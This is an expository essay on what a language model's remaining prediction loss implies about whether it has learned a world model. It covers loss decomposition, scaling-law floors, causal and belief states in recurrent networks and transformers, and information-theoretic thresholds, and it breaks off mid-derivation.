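# What a language model's remaining loss shows about the computations it has learned

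## The argument from perfect prediction and the gap it leaves

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to everything that could come next. Developers make one by training a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or more adjustable numbers, on text from websites, books and code. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the network gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training program compares those probabilities with the token that came next, and an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the numbers slightly to make that token more probable. This repeats over trillions of tokens.

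AI companies then train most models further, largely with reinforcement learning. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that the outputs are no longer pure predictions after this training. The argument from prediction, which concerns the earlier stage, is that text records events, people and their reasoning, so a program that predicted text perfectly would have to model the world the text came from. It is much less clear what follows about real networks, because they predict imperfectly.

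### Measuring a prediction

The loss on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. "Loss" on its own, or cross-entropy, means the average of this quantity over a body of text. Loss is measured in bits with base-2 logarithms and in nats with natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A token given probability 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit, and one given probability 1/1024 has a loss of 10 bits. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) describes the loss on an outcome as the number of bits or nats needed to encode it with a code built from the model's probabilities, so a model that predicts text better can also compress it more.

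Suppose that in some body of text the words "She put the ice cream in the" continue in only three ways, and that a model has learned the three words but not their frequencies:

| Next word | True frequency | Model's probability | Loss when this word comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| freezer | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| bowl | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| fridge | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 bit |

The model's average loss here is ½ × 2 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 1 = 1.75 bits. A model that gave each word its true frequency would average ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits, and any other probabilities would give a higher average. So 1.5 bits of the loss come from the text itself, which can continue in different ways, and the other 0.25 bits come from the model's error.

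### The floor and the reducible loss

The same split holds for any model and any text. Write $P(y \mid x)$ for the true probability of token $y$ after context $x$, and $Q(y \mid x)$ for the model's. The loss is

$$L(Q) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[-\sum_y P(y \mid x)\log Q(y \mid x)\Big].$$

Since $\log Q = \log P - \log (P/Q)$, this separates into

$$L(Q) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[-\sum_y P(y \mid x)\log P(y \mid x)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_y P(y \mid x)\log\frac{P(y \mid x)}{Q(y \mid x)}\Big].$$

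The left-hand term is the entropy of the next token given the context. This term, the *floor* or irreducible loss, does not depend on the model. The right-hand term is the *reducible loss*, the average over contexts of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true distribution to the model's. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) describes KL divergence as the expected number of extra bits needed to encode data from one distribution with a code optimised for another. KL divergence cannot be negative, because the inequality $\ln z \le z - 1$ gives $\sum P \ln (Q/P) \le \sum (Q - P) \le 0$, and equality requires $Q = P$. A predictor whose probabilities equal the true ones on every context that occurs therefore has zero reducible loss, so its total loss equals the floor, as *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) also notes. Such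 a predictor is the *global optimum*.

*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) extends the compression interpretation to whole texts. If an efficient model's total loss exceeds the entropy by δ bits, the model can be used to build an efficient compressor whose average output exceeds the entropy by at most δ + 2 bits.

The floor depends on how much context the predictor sees. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) derive the split separately for each context length and point out that a longer context cannot raise the entropy of the next token. Someone guessing the next word of a detective story from only the previous three words has a higher floor than someone who has read from page one.

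For natural text nobody knows the true probabilities, so nobody can calculate the floor. Researchers estimate it with a *scaling law*, a fitted formula for how loss falls as model size, data or training steps grow. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, used the form

$$L(x) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{x_0}{x}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $x$ is, say, the number of parameters. The constant $L_\infty$ is the *fitted floor*. Reading it as the entropy of the data takes an assumption, which Henighan and colleagues state: with unlimited data and then unlimited size, the network could match the true distribution exactly. If the architecture falls short of that, the curve will level off above the real floor. The fit can also fail to find a floor. For images shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels the constant came out at 3.12 nats per token, but the language data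 of the time fitted a power law with no constant, and Henighan and colleagues wrote that they could not yet estimate the entropy of natural language.

A model's measured loss can be close to a fitted floor. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) reports a fitted floor of 0.317 nats per byte on recent text and a loss of 0.334 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, the best model it measured. If the fitted floor were the real one, that model's reducible loss would be the difference, which is under 0.017. The paper states that its measured losses are not entropy estimates.

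*Conditional mutual information* is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another when a third is already known. In a file of chess games, let $X$ be the last move, $Z$ the position on the board and $Y$ the next move. If $H$ is entropy, then $I(Y; Z \mid X) = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, Z)$ is how many bits of uncertainty about the next move the position removes once the last move is known.

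A *belief state* is a summary of the past that predicts the whole future as accurately as the full past does. For example, if a text records tosses of a single coin of unknown bias, the counts of heads and tails so far are a belief state, because knowing the order of the tosses doesn't help predict later ones.

A *shortcut*, by contrast, is a rule that predicts well on the training distribution without tracking the process that generated the data. For example, a network can lower its loss on chess games by predicting a recapture on the same square after a capture, without representing where most of the pieces are.

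### What counts as a world model

People who argue about whether networks have *world models* often mean different things by the term. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes a definition that researchers can test. A network turns its input into internal activations, and then turns those into an output. The activations contain a world model if a simple function, typically a linear one, can extract from them a simplified description of the world the input comes from, such as the position on a game board.

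That alone is too easy to satisfy, so Li and colleagues add conditions. The world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function could extract the same description directly from the input. It is "emergent" only if no such function could extract the description from the output either, since a network that must output the board position will obviously represent it. It is "causal" if it helps determine what the network does. Their example is a 2017 network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which one neuron tracked the reviewer's mood. When researchers fixed that neuron's value, the network wrote positive or negative continuations depending on the value they chose. The neuron did not determine which character came next, so it was only a partial model of the world.

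This definition requires only a representation of the current state. In model-based reinforcement learning, "world model" usually also covers how actions change that state. *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model* (2026) is stricter in another way. It reserves the term for the full probability distribution over next states, which excludes a network that has learned only the average next state. In one simple linear process, the squared error from rolling that average forward grew from 0.998 to 5.10 by the sixteenth step.

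Researchers also disagree about whether correct behaviour is enough for a world model, and this disagreement matters more for the argument from prediction. Some say that a system has a world model if its answers are all correct. Li and colleagues reject this, using tic-tac-toe as an example. A program could look up each sequence of moves in a table and return the resulting board with perfect accuracy, but it would be odd to say that the table has a model of the game. Under the behavioural definition, a system that predicts perfectly comes close to having a world model by stipulation. From here on, "world model" means an internal state that tracks the state of the process behind the data and that the network uses to make its predictions. Under this definition, we would still have to find out whether a network that predicts perfectly has a world model.

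### The argument from the optimum

The best-known form of the argument is in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, by the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023). He argued that predicting a text can be much harder than producing it, so training on human writing need not limit a model to the intelligence of the people who wrote it. Somewhere on the internet there is probably a list in which each entry gives the product of two primes, then the first prime, then the second. Writing the list only requires multiplying primes, but predicting the primes from their product requires factoring it. Lists of hashes followed by their plaintexts are similar, because a hash is easy to compute but meant to be infeasible to invert. More ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. The results section of a scientific paper depends on the outcome of an experiment, and a news report depends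 on events that perhaps no human could have foreseen. Yudkowsky concluded from such cases that the task on which OpenAI's GPT models are trained is harder than being an actual human.

In the prime list, the product determines its factors, so the floor on the factors' tokens is close to zero, however hard the factoring is. A model that cannot factor large numbers still has high loss on most digits of the first prime (the second then follows by division), and all of that loss counts as reducible. The floor is thus a limit for a predictor with unlimited computing power. Mazor and colleagues prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that for some data every efficient predictor stays far above the floor.

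The list shows that the objective keeps rewarding improvement past the human level, but it gives no reason to expect that any given network will learn to factor. Commenters who later reviewed *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* defended it on this narrower reading, and one granted that the minimum of a loss function is little guide to the loss a particular system could reach.

An earlier essay, *The Scaling Hypothesis* (Gwern, 2020), written after the release of GPT-3, tried to connect the optimum with the losses that networks pass through on the way. It traces a model's loss, in bits per character, as it falls. Random guessing among byte values gives a loss of 8 bits. Learning letter frequencies reduces this to about 5, and learning spelling and punctuation reduces it to 3 or 4. Learning associations between words brings it below 3. Around 2 bits the sentences start to make sense, and between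 1 and 2 the samples sound human for a few sentences at a time. After that the remaining errors are rare and subtle, and each has little effect on the average loss. Gwern's example is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that chose between "he" and "she" at random would lose one bit at the pronoun, or about 0.014 bits per character over the sentence's 73 characters. Keeping track of whether a character in a story is alive or dead lowers the average by even less, under a ten-thousandth of a bit.

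Gwern estimated human performance at about 0.7 bits per character and attributed the gap between that figure and the models of 2020 to weaknesses in causal reasoning, common sense and the understanding of other minds. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base has since reached a lower measured loss of 0.334 nats per byte, or 0.48 bits per byte. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different texts and a character can take more than one byte. Even a fair comparison would not show that a model has learned these abilities, because it can beat people on average through its knowledge of names, quotations and boilerplate and still do worse than they do on the rare tokens that depend on reasoning.

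In the essay, Gwern granted that a low enough loss would require intelligence, but also asked, "how could you prove that would happen in practice?" There might not be enough text in existence, the models might be far too small, the architecture might be wrong for abstraction, or models might keep learning surface facts indefinitely. Gwern was persuaded by GPT-3's performance, which is a different kind of evidence from the argument about the optimum.

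In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2021) divided the enthusiasts' case into four steps. The blogger wrote the post in July 2021 and published it that November, with a note saying they no longer endorsed every claim in it.

1. Loss will keep falling as developers add computing power and data.
2. It could well keep falling all the way to the entropy of text.
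3. A model that captured every pattern in text would have a large fraction of all human capabilities taken together.
4. Falling loss makes models smarter fast enough to matter.

nostalgebraist accepted the first three and rejected the last. Suppose the optimum really is a general intelligence. It still makes all the difference whether a noticeable gain in intelligence takes ten times the resources or $10^{100}$ times. In one version of the worry, most of the abilities that people care about sit in the very last sliver of loss above the entropy, a difference so small that it would take vastly larger test sets to tell it from sampling noise. The arithmetic makes this easy to imagine. If some kind of reasoning comes into play once in a million characters and saves 10 bits each time, mastering it lowers the average loss by 0.00001 bits per character.

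Gwern's essay discusses the same observation under the heading "The last bits are deepest" and finds it encouraging. A small remaining loss may correspond to a great deal that is worth learning, but the model may equally have failed to learn it. Henighan and colleagues had found something similar in image models. After further training to classify pictures, larger models kept improving at the task even at sizes where their predictive loss had nearly reached the fitted floor. Only measurement can establish whether feasible reductions in loss have brought new abilities in language.

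Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, agreed with Yudkowsky that a GPT is a predictor and that in the limit it would far exceed humans. He then asked whether a model works things out for itself in order to predict what a person would write, or reaches useful conclusions by predicting what a person would write, using steps of human reasoning it picked up from the text. The loss function does not settle this. Christiano proposed comparing the model's direct prediction of how a news story turns out with its prediction of a human thinking step by step about how the story turns out. To the extent that the second method gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from copying human steps. Copying would add almost nothing in the limit of perfect prediction, but Christiano expected AI to transform the world well before then, so how much models rely on it is an empirical question.

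He also objected to the argument about difficulty. GPTs are nowhere near the best possible loss, he wrote, and how hard a task is to do perfectly means little for a system that stops far short of that. He gave the example of a game of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, encrypted with RSA. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is very hard. But a player who ignores the ciphertext still wins a third of the time, which takes no skill. If the opponent chooses at random and the task is to predict the move, the lowest possible loss is zero, and the loss from ignoring the ciphertext is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A trained network would most likely stay at 1.58 bits.

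Jan Kulveit, another researcher in the same thread, put the point in terms of limited resources. Real systems can't predict everything, so their resources have to go where they improve predictions most. Emulating the process behind a person's systematic mistakes may take little computation and be worthwhile. Predicting that person's random slips would take enormous computation for a tiny gain, so a bounded predictor will mostly not do it. Kulveit observed that you can infer very little about what a system will do from what would minimize its loss.

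### Three claims that are easy to run together

Much of the disagreement comes from sliding between claims of different strength. Let $R(m)$ be the reducible loss of a model $m$.

*A world model is sufficient for low loss.* Some models contain a world model and have arbitrarily small $R(m)$. For example, a network that computed a belief state and then the correct probabilities from it would reach the lowest possible loss.

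*A world model is necessary at the optimum.* When people say that perfect prediction demands understanding, they roughly mean that if $R(m) = 0$, then $m$ contains a world model. The decomposition alone doesn't establish this, because an optimal lookup table would also have $R(m) = 0$. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context of 1,000, such a table needs $10^{5000}$ rows, which no physical computer could hold, so a limit on size can rule it out. But the argument then depends partly on that limit, and we have to ask what else the limit rules out.

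*A world model is necessary at some reachable loss.* There is a threshold $\varepsilon > 0$, reachable by training, such that every network of feasible size with $R(m) < \varepsilon$ contains a world model. We need this claim to infer anything about a real network from its loss.

None of these follows from the one before it. The fact that a world model would be sufficient is no evidence that one is necessary. A condition that holds when the excess loss is exactly zero can also fail at every positive value. For example, a network can lack a capacity entirely and still come within 0.00001 bits of the floor. The answer can also differ from one part of the world to another, because a distinction that matters for every tenth token affects the average loss much more than one that matters for every millionth.

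The physics example in *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?* shows how the claims can be confused. The page argues that if an AI can predict a professor's novel answer to a question the first time the answer appears, it must be able to do novel reasoning about physics at least as well as the professor. This is plausible as a conditional claim about ability. But the condition is a strong assumption, because a low average loss does not establish that the model predicts those particular tokens well. The conclusion also concerns only what the system can do, so it leaves open how the system does it internally.

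The methods a network uses to predict text can differ greatly from the prediction task it is scored on. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander compares training with evolution. Evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction, which explains why people have brains that can do arithmetic. But someone adding two numbers isn't necessarily thinking about reproduction, and knowing what brains were selected for wouldn't tell a biologist how they add. Alexander's example from AI is how Anthropic's model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Anthropic's researchers found that the network represents quantities such as the position in the line along twisted curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curves. They had to look inside the network to find this method, even though the task is literally next-token prediction.

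Alexander uses the analogy against people who call language models "just" next-token predictors, and suggests that the inside of a model probably looks like a world model. But by the same reasoning, we shouldn't be confident that it does. Training selects a mechanism because it lowers the loss or comes along with something that does, but knowing this doesn't identify the mechanism. The formula for $L(Q)$ depends on the network only through its output probabilities $Q$, so two networks with the same outputs have the same loss, even if they compute those outputs differently. To infer a mechanism from a loss, we also need to know something about which networks can have that loss, given their size and computing power, or which of them gradient descent tends to find.

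## What perfect prediction does and does not require inside a network

The argument from perfect prediction is about a network with zero reducible loss, which gives the true probabilities after every context that occurs. No real language model does this. The usual output layer, a softmax, can't do it when the next token is certain, because it never gives a probability of exactly 1.

Zero reducible loss doesn't determine how a network computes the probabilities or what it outputs after contexts that never occur. In a small artificial language, for example, every string is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's (ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on). One network could keep a count that goes up with each a and down with each b, and end the string when the count returns to zero. Another could find the position of the first b and end the string at twice the length of the run of a's before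 it. Both networks give the same probabilities on every prefix of a valid string, so they have the same loss. If the prompt is "abaa", which begins no valid string, the first network has a count of two and would write "bb". The second should already have ended the string after two characters, and the loss doesn't constrain what it does next.

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, on this language. They gave it eight-character prompts in which an a follows a b. Averaged over 20 random seeds, 43.7% of the completed strings still had equal numbers of a's and b's. Two other models, trained with an extra loss term on helpful or poisoned data, reached the same minimal test loss but scored very differently on these prompts. The loss is the same whatever a model does on these prompts, so the 43.7% comes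 from the architecture and the training method.

### Why an optimal predictor has to keep some pasts apart

The case for necessity is about what a predictor must remember. *Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 2001) puts two pasts in the same group if every possible future has the same probability after both, and calls these groups *causal states*. The causal state is as useful for prediction as the whole past, so it is a belief state, and it is the one that keeps the least information about the past.

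Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that any other grouping of pasts that predicts futures of every length as well as the causal states do must be finer, meaning that each of its groups lies inside a single causal state, apart from pasts with probability zero. If a group mixed pasts from two causal states, a predictor given only the group would have to average their different distributions over futures, which increases the uncertainty.

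This theorem is about predicting the whole future. Shalizi and Crutchfield point out that if only the next few symbols mattered, merging pasts that differ only later would cost nothing. A language model's loss scores one token at a time, so it may look as if the theorem doesn't apply. For a recurrent network, it does. Such a network keeps a single vector, updates it with each new token, and makes every prediction from that vector alone. Suppose the vector is the same after two pasts $a$ and $b$. Then it is also the same after $aw$ and $bw$, whatever text $w$ comes next, so the network's predictions are the same there too. If the reducible loss is zero, those predictions are correct, which gives

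$$P(y \mid aw) = P(y \mid bw)$$

for every $w$ that can follow. Multiplying these probabilities along a continuation shows that $a$ and $b$ give the same probability to every future. An optimal recurrent network can therefore merge two pasts only if their futures are the same, and its vector is always a belief state.

An example from *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) shows why it matters that the loss also scores later tokens. A process emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Suppose two observers start watching at unknown points in the cycle. The first sees 01 and knows that a random bit comes next. The second sees 10 and can't tell whether the 0 was the random bit or the start of a new cycle, so the next symbol is again equally likely to be 0 or 1. If it is 0, the first observer knows that another 0 follows,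 and the second knows that a 1 follows. A recurrent network that used the same internal state for 01 and 10 could still predict the next symbol as well as possible. But if that symbol was 0, its loss on the following symbol would average at least one bit, when it could have predicted that symbol with certainty if it had kept 01 and 10 separate.

### The claim about transformers

A transformer can carry information in many vectors instead of passing it all through one. At each position in the text, it computes one vector per layer, and a mechanism called attention lets each layer use the previous layer's vectors from earlier positions. These vectors make up the network's *residual stream*.

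In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025), Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues say Shai and colleagues showed that transformers that minimise next-token loss "must internally represent" the probabilities of the entire future. Riechers and Shai worked on both papers, but the earlier one is more cautious. In it, Shai and colleagues take the result for recurrent networks from Shalizi and Crutchfield and call its implication for transformers "much less obvious". They propose as a hypothesis that, at every position, the layers taken together must contain all the information about the past that is needed to predict the future. They reason, as in the 01 example, that a detail that makes no difference to the next token may make a difference later, so a network that discarded it would lose accuracy then. They also found belief states in transformers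 trained on small artificial processes, but such experiments can't show that every optimal transformer must have them.

### The strings ACA and BCB

Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *The Belief State Transformer*, prove that a next-token predictor can be optimal even though the vector going into its output layer is not a belief state. Their data consist of two strings, ACA and BCB, each with probability 1/2. Their predictor turns each context into a vector with two coordinates and computes its prediction from that vector:

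| Context | Hidden vector | Prediction | Loss on the next letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing yet) | (−1, −1) | A or B, 1/2 each | 1 bit |
| A | (−1, 1) | C | 0 |
| B | (−1, 1) | C | 0 |
| AC | (1, −1) | A | 0 |
| BC | (1, 1) | B | 0 |

The total loss is 1 bit. This is the entropy of a choice between two equally likely strings, so the reducible loss is zero.

The vector after the first letter is not a belief state, because it isn't enough to predict the rest of the string. The rest is CA after A and CB after B, but the vector is (−1, 1) in both cases, so any function of it produces the same distribution in both and must be wrong in at least one.

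The transformer still gets the last letter right because it computes the vector for AC from the letters A and C, not from the vector for A. A recurrent network couldn't do this, but a transformer can because attention gives it access to earlier tokens. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, give this as the reason why next-token training puts no pressure on a transformer to compress everything it needs into one vector at each step. The final vector at the first position doesn't distinguish A from B, but the lowest layer at that position still represents the letter itself, which here is all the information about the past needed to predict the last letter.

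The example therefore rules out a claim about the final vector, but not Shai and colleagues' hypothesis about all the layers together. A slightly longer example rules out the hypothesis too, at least as a claim about what optimality requires. Suppose the strings are ACCA and BCCB. At the second position, the transformer has to predict C in both strings, which it can do without looking at the first letter. At the third position, it uses attention to look up the first letter and predicts the same letter again. This network has zero reducible loss, even though no layer at the second position contains any information about the first letter, which determines the last.

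In an optimal transformer, the vectors at all the positions so far must together distinguish pasts with different futures. This is a weak requirement, because those vectors include representations of the input tokens. If trained transformers build belief states at every position, as the experiments suggest, the explanation has to involve how gradient descent finds solutions.

For the final vector, the usual output layer leads to a stronger conclusion than Hu and colleagues' theorem, which only establishes that some optimal predictor merges A with B. Let $f(x)$ be the final vector after context $x$, with $M$ coordinates. The output layer has a vector $g(y)$ for each token $y$ and makes the token's probability proportional to $\exp(f(x)\cdot g(y))$. For any fixed token $y_0$,

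$$\log\frac{Q(y\mid x)}{Q(y_0\mid x)} = f(x)\cdot\big(g(y)-g(y_0)\big).$$

If $M$ of the differences $g(y)-g(y_0)$ are linearly independent, these equations determine $f(x)$ from the next-token probabilities. Two contexts with the same next-token probabilities must then have the same final vector, even if their probabilities for later tokens differ. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, note that models like GPT-2 easily meet this kind of condition, because they have about 50,000 tokens and far fewer coordinates. Exactly equal next-token probabilities are probably rare in natural text, because two contexts with different futures will usually give at least slightly different probabilities to some tokens. The final vector can carry the distinction in those small differences.

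Changing the training objective can make belief states necessary, though predicting further ahead isn't always enough. Hu and colleagues give the example of four equally likely strings, DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA. After either D or S, each of the next two letters is equally likely to be A or B. A network that predicts the two letters separately can therefore represent D and S the same way. It then loses the information that the letters match after D and differ after S.

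Teoh and colleagues add a different condition, which ordinary next-token training doesn't include. The next hidden vector must be predictable from the current one and the next token. They prove that a network that meets this condition and predicts the next token perfectly has a belief state at every position. The encoding for ACA and BCB fails the condition because (−1, 1) followed by C leads to (1, −1) in one string and to (1, 1) in the other. The condition makes the hidden vectors behave like those of a recurrent network, so the argument for recurrent networks applies.

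### Knowing enough for the next token

Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, separates these requirements explicitly. In Hong's terms, a summary of the past is sufficient if the true next-token probabilities are a function of it. This is weaker than being a belief state. The vector (−1, 1) is sufficient after A or B, because C is certain in both cases. If a summary merges pasts whose next-token probabilities differ, the best achievable loss rises above the floor by

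$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\bar\pi)\big],$$

where $\pi$ is the true next-token distribution and $\bar\pi$ is its average over the pasts that share a summary. No later processing of the summary can remove this excess. If the merged pasts agree about the next token, the excess is zero, however much they differ about what comes later.

Even where the loss requires the network to make a distinction, it doesn't determine how the network represents that distinction. Multiplying every final vector by an invertible matrix $G$ and the output layer's matrix by $G^{-1}$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Hong concludes that the loss can identify a hidden state only up to such a change of coordinates. A researcher who looks inside an optimal network therefore has no reason to expect one neuron to stand for one feature of the world.

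Nielsen and colleagues present a proof that if two networks give exactly the same probabilities, their final vectors can differ only by an invertible linear map. The proof assumes that both networks' final vectors have the same number of coordinates and that one of the networks has enough variety in its vectors.

That conclusion depends on the two networks' predictions being exactly equal. For any positive KL divergence, however small, Nielsen and colleagues can construct two networks whose predictions diverge by less than that amount but whose final vectors are not related by any linear map. In their construction, both networks strongly favour the same token in each context, but the second network arranges the groups of contexts differently in space. Making the output layer's vectors longer brings both networks closer to certainty, so the divergence between them shrinks towards zero while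 the two arrangements stay as different as before.

Hong's last obstruction is about networks that run for several steps without producing text. Some recent systems feed a hidden vector back into the network several times before writing the next token, which is meant to work as silent reasoning. Suppose the hidden state has two parts, $T$ and $s$. The output layer uses only $T$, which is sufficient to predict the next token, so the token loss can be optimal. Each time a token arrives, $s$ takes a random step with an average squared size of $\rho$. The best guess for the next value of $s$ is its current value. If the system applies that rule $H$ times without seeing new tokens, the expected squared error in $s$ grows to $H\rho$.

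The error doesn't always grow without limit. In another of Hong's examples, the state shrinks by a factor of 0.9 at each step before the noise arrives. If the error after one step is 1, it is about 4.29 after eight steps and 5.08 after sixteen, and it never exceeds about 5.26. In both examples the error comes from unpredictable noise, so it isn't a failure of training. Because the output layer ignores $s$, the drift in the first example affects the text only if another part of the system uses $s$. Still, the examples show that a perfect token loss does not guarantee that the hidden state can serve as a simulator.

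### Lookup tables and limited resources

The lookup table from the previous section has a separate row for every context, so it never merges two pasts with different futures and satisfies everything the theorem about causal states requires. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) makes a similar point about world models in general. It defines a world model statistically, as a state that makes the rest of the past irrelevant to what happens next. Under this definition the complete history is itself a world model, which the paper compares to Funes, the Borges character who cannot forget anything.

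So even for recurrent networks, perfect prediction only guarantees that the network keeps enough distinctions between pasts. It may keep many more than it needs and treat equivalent pasts as unrelated. An optimal network also need not contain anything that resembles the parts of the process. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden mechanisms can generate the same data, and a predictor that has only the data cannot tell them apart. The data do determine the smallest set of states that a predictor could compute from the past and use for optimal prediction. Rosas and colleagues prove that this set is unique up to relabelling, in a setting that also allows for actions.

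A limit on memory can force a network to use a process's causal states. If a process has twelve causal states, an optimal recurrent predictor limited to twelve states must have exactly one for each. The network then tracks the process's causal state and predicts from it, so it has a world model in the sense used here. With thirteen states, it could split one of the twelve in two without predicting any better, and with enough states it could memorise long stretches of the process's history. We can therefore infer much from the limit only if it is close to the minimum.

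A network can't predict perfectly if its vectors have fewer dimensions than perfect prediction requires. Shai and colleagues expect this for natural language, where the belief states would have more dimensions than a transformer's vectors. If transformers represent those belief states at all, they must compress them, and the theorems about zero loss don't determine which distinctions they keep.

Limits on computation can also prevent a network from reaching the optimum, as in Yudkowsky's example of a list of products and their prime factors. Cao and Vempala (2025) start from a similar example in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* and ask what follows if a network's loss is at or near the lowest achievable at its size.

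Their answer uses *distinguishers*, which are programs that look at a prefix and the next $k$ tokens and output 0 or 1. For example, a distinguisher might output 1 when a step in a calculation is wrong. Its advantage $\alpha$ is the difference between how often it outputs 1 on the model's continuations and on real ones. Cao and Vempala prove that if $\alpha$ is positive, lowering the probability of the continuations that the distinguisher flags reduces the loss by at least $\alpha^2/4k$ per token, and that a somewhat larger recurrent network can make this correction itself. So if moving to the larger size lowers the best achievable loss by less than $\varepsilon^2/4k$, no distinguisher within the allowed size and running time can have an advantage greater than $\varepsilon$. For windows of 10 tokens and an advantage of 0.1, the threshold is 0.00025 nats per token.

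This is one of the few results that derive something like competence from imperfect prediction. If a small program can check the calculations in the training data, a network that meets the condition must usually get them right, at least within the window. The network's required size doesn't depend on the length of the documents and grows only polynomially with the window, but the bound on its running time grows faster than exponentially with the window.

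The guarantee covers only the network's output text, so a network that meets it could use any method that passes the checks. It also assumes that training finds the lowest loss possible at a given size, and nobody has shown that gradient descent does.

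## When a small reducible loss makes a distinction necessary

Cao and Vempala's guarantee covers the text that a network generates, but not which facts about the context the network uses. A simpler result connects the loss to the use of particular facts, and it holds even for networks that still have some reducible loss. It starts from the excess loss that Hong calculates for a predictor that treats contexts with different next-token probabilities as the same.

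### The information threshold

Let $X$ be the context, $Y$ the next token and $S$ a summary of the context, such as its last three words. A predictor relies on $S$ alone if it gives the same probabilities after any two contexts that share a summary, so we can write its probabilities as $Q(y \mid S)$. Let $P(y \mid S)$ be the true distribution of the next token for someone who knows only the summary. For every context and next token,

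$$\log\frac{P(Y\mid X)}{Q(Y\mid S)} = \log\frac{P(Y\mid X)}{P(Y\mid S)} + \log\frac{P(Y\mid S)}{Q(Y\mid S)}.$$

Averaging over the data turns the left-hand side into the reducible loss and gives

$$R(Q) = I(Y;X\mid S) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid S)\,\|\,Q(\cdot\mid S)\big)\big].$$

The conditional mutual information, $I(Y;X\mid S) = H(Y\mid S) - H(Y\mid X)$, is Hong's excess, the cost of what the summary leaves out. The KL term is the cost of using the summary badly. It can't be negative, so

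$$R(Q) \ge I(Y;X\mid S).$$

In *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, Chedid (2026) applies this decomposition to transformers and credits it to a 2024 paper by Silva and colleagues. In *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, Suwandi (2026) proves a version for agents with limited memory and shows that a predictor can reach the bound by using its summary perfectly. For example, if the next token repeats an earlier toss of a fair coin, a predictor that has not retained the toss incurs one bit of loss, and further training cannot reduce that loss unless the predictor starts to retain the toss.

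Chedid gives an example in which the distinction matters less. Two contexts are equally common, and either of the same two tokens can follow each. The first token has probability 0.9 after one context and 0.1 after the other. A predictor whose summary is the same for both contexts does best by giving each token a probability of 1/2, and its reducible loss is then 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.368 nats. If it gives the tokens 0.6 and 0.4 in both contexts instead, its loss rises by another 0.020 nats. Better use of the summary can remove the 0.020 but not the 0.368.

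The same thing happens in models that predict the next screen of a phone app from the current one. After a user has moved a file, the current screen may look exactly as it would if the file were still in its old place. If the two histories are equally common and always lead to different next screens, a model that sees only the current screen loses at least ln 2, or 0.693 nats, on that prediction. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) tested existing models on 800 pairs of this kind. Showing the models the whole history fixed only some of their failures, while giving them the relevant hidden state directly fixed most of them. The whole history leaves no information out, so the failures that remained when the models saw it came from the KL term.

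### What a model below the threshold must be doing

The inequality also implies that a model whose reducible loss is below $I(Y;X\mid S)$ isn't relying on $S$ alone. It must make different predictions after some contexts that have the same summary. This holds for any architecture and needs no assumption about training, but it concerns only one summary and one distribution of text.

The choice of summary determines what a loss below the threshold shows. In the file of chess games, let $S$ be the last move. A model below the threshold must use something else about the game, but it might use the last three moves without ever working out the position. To show that it needs the position, we would need a summary that includes everything a shortcut could use. If contexts with the same summary differ in only one way that affects the next token, the model must respond to that difference, at least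 in some cases.

A researcher can apply the threshold without knowing the floor, because adding the floor to both sides shows that any predictor that relies on $S$ alone has a total loss of at least $H(Y\mid S)$. But $H(Y\mid S)$ is hard to measure. The researcher could train a second network that sees only $S$ and use its loss as the threshold, but that network may use $S$ imperfectly, so its loss may be well above $H(Y\mid S)$. Another model could then have a lower loss than the second network while still relying on $S$ alone.

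A model just below the threshold needs to use only a little of the missing information. Let $\delta = I(Y;X\mid S)$, let the model's reducible loss be $\varepsilon < \delta$, and let $M$ be the list of probabilities it gives after a context. Since the model predicts from $M$, the inequality with $M$ as the summary gives $I(Y;X\mid M) \le \varepsilon$. The chain rule for mutual information then gives

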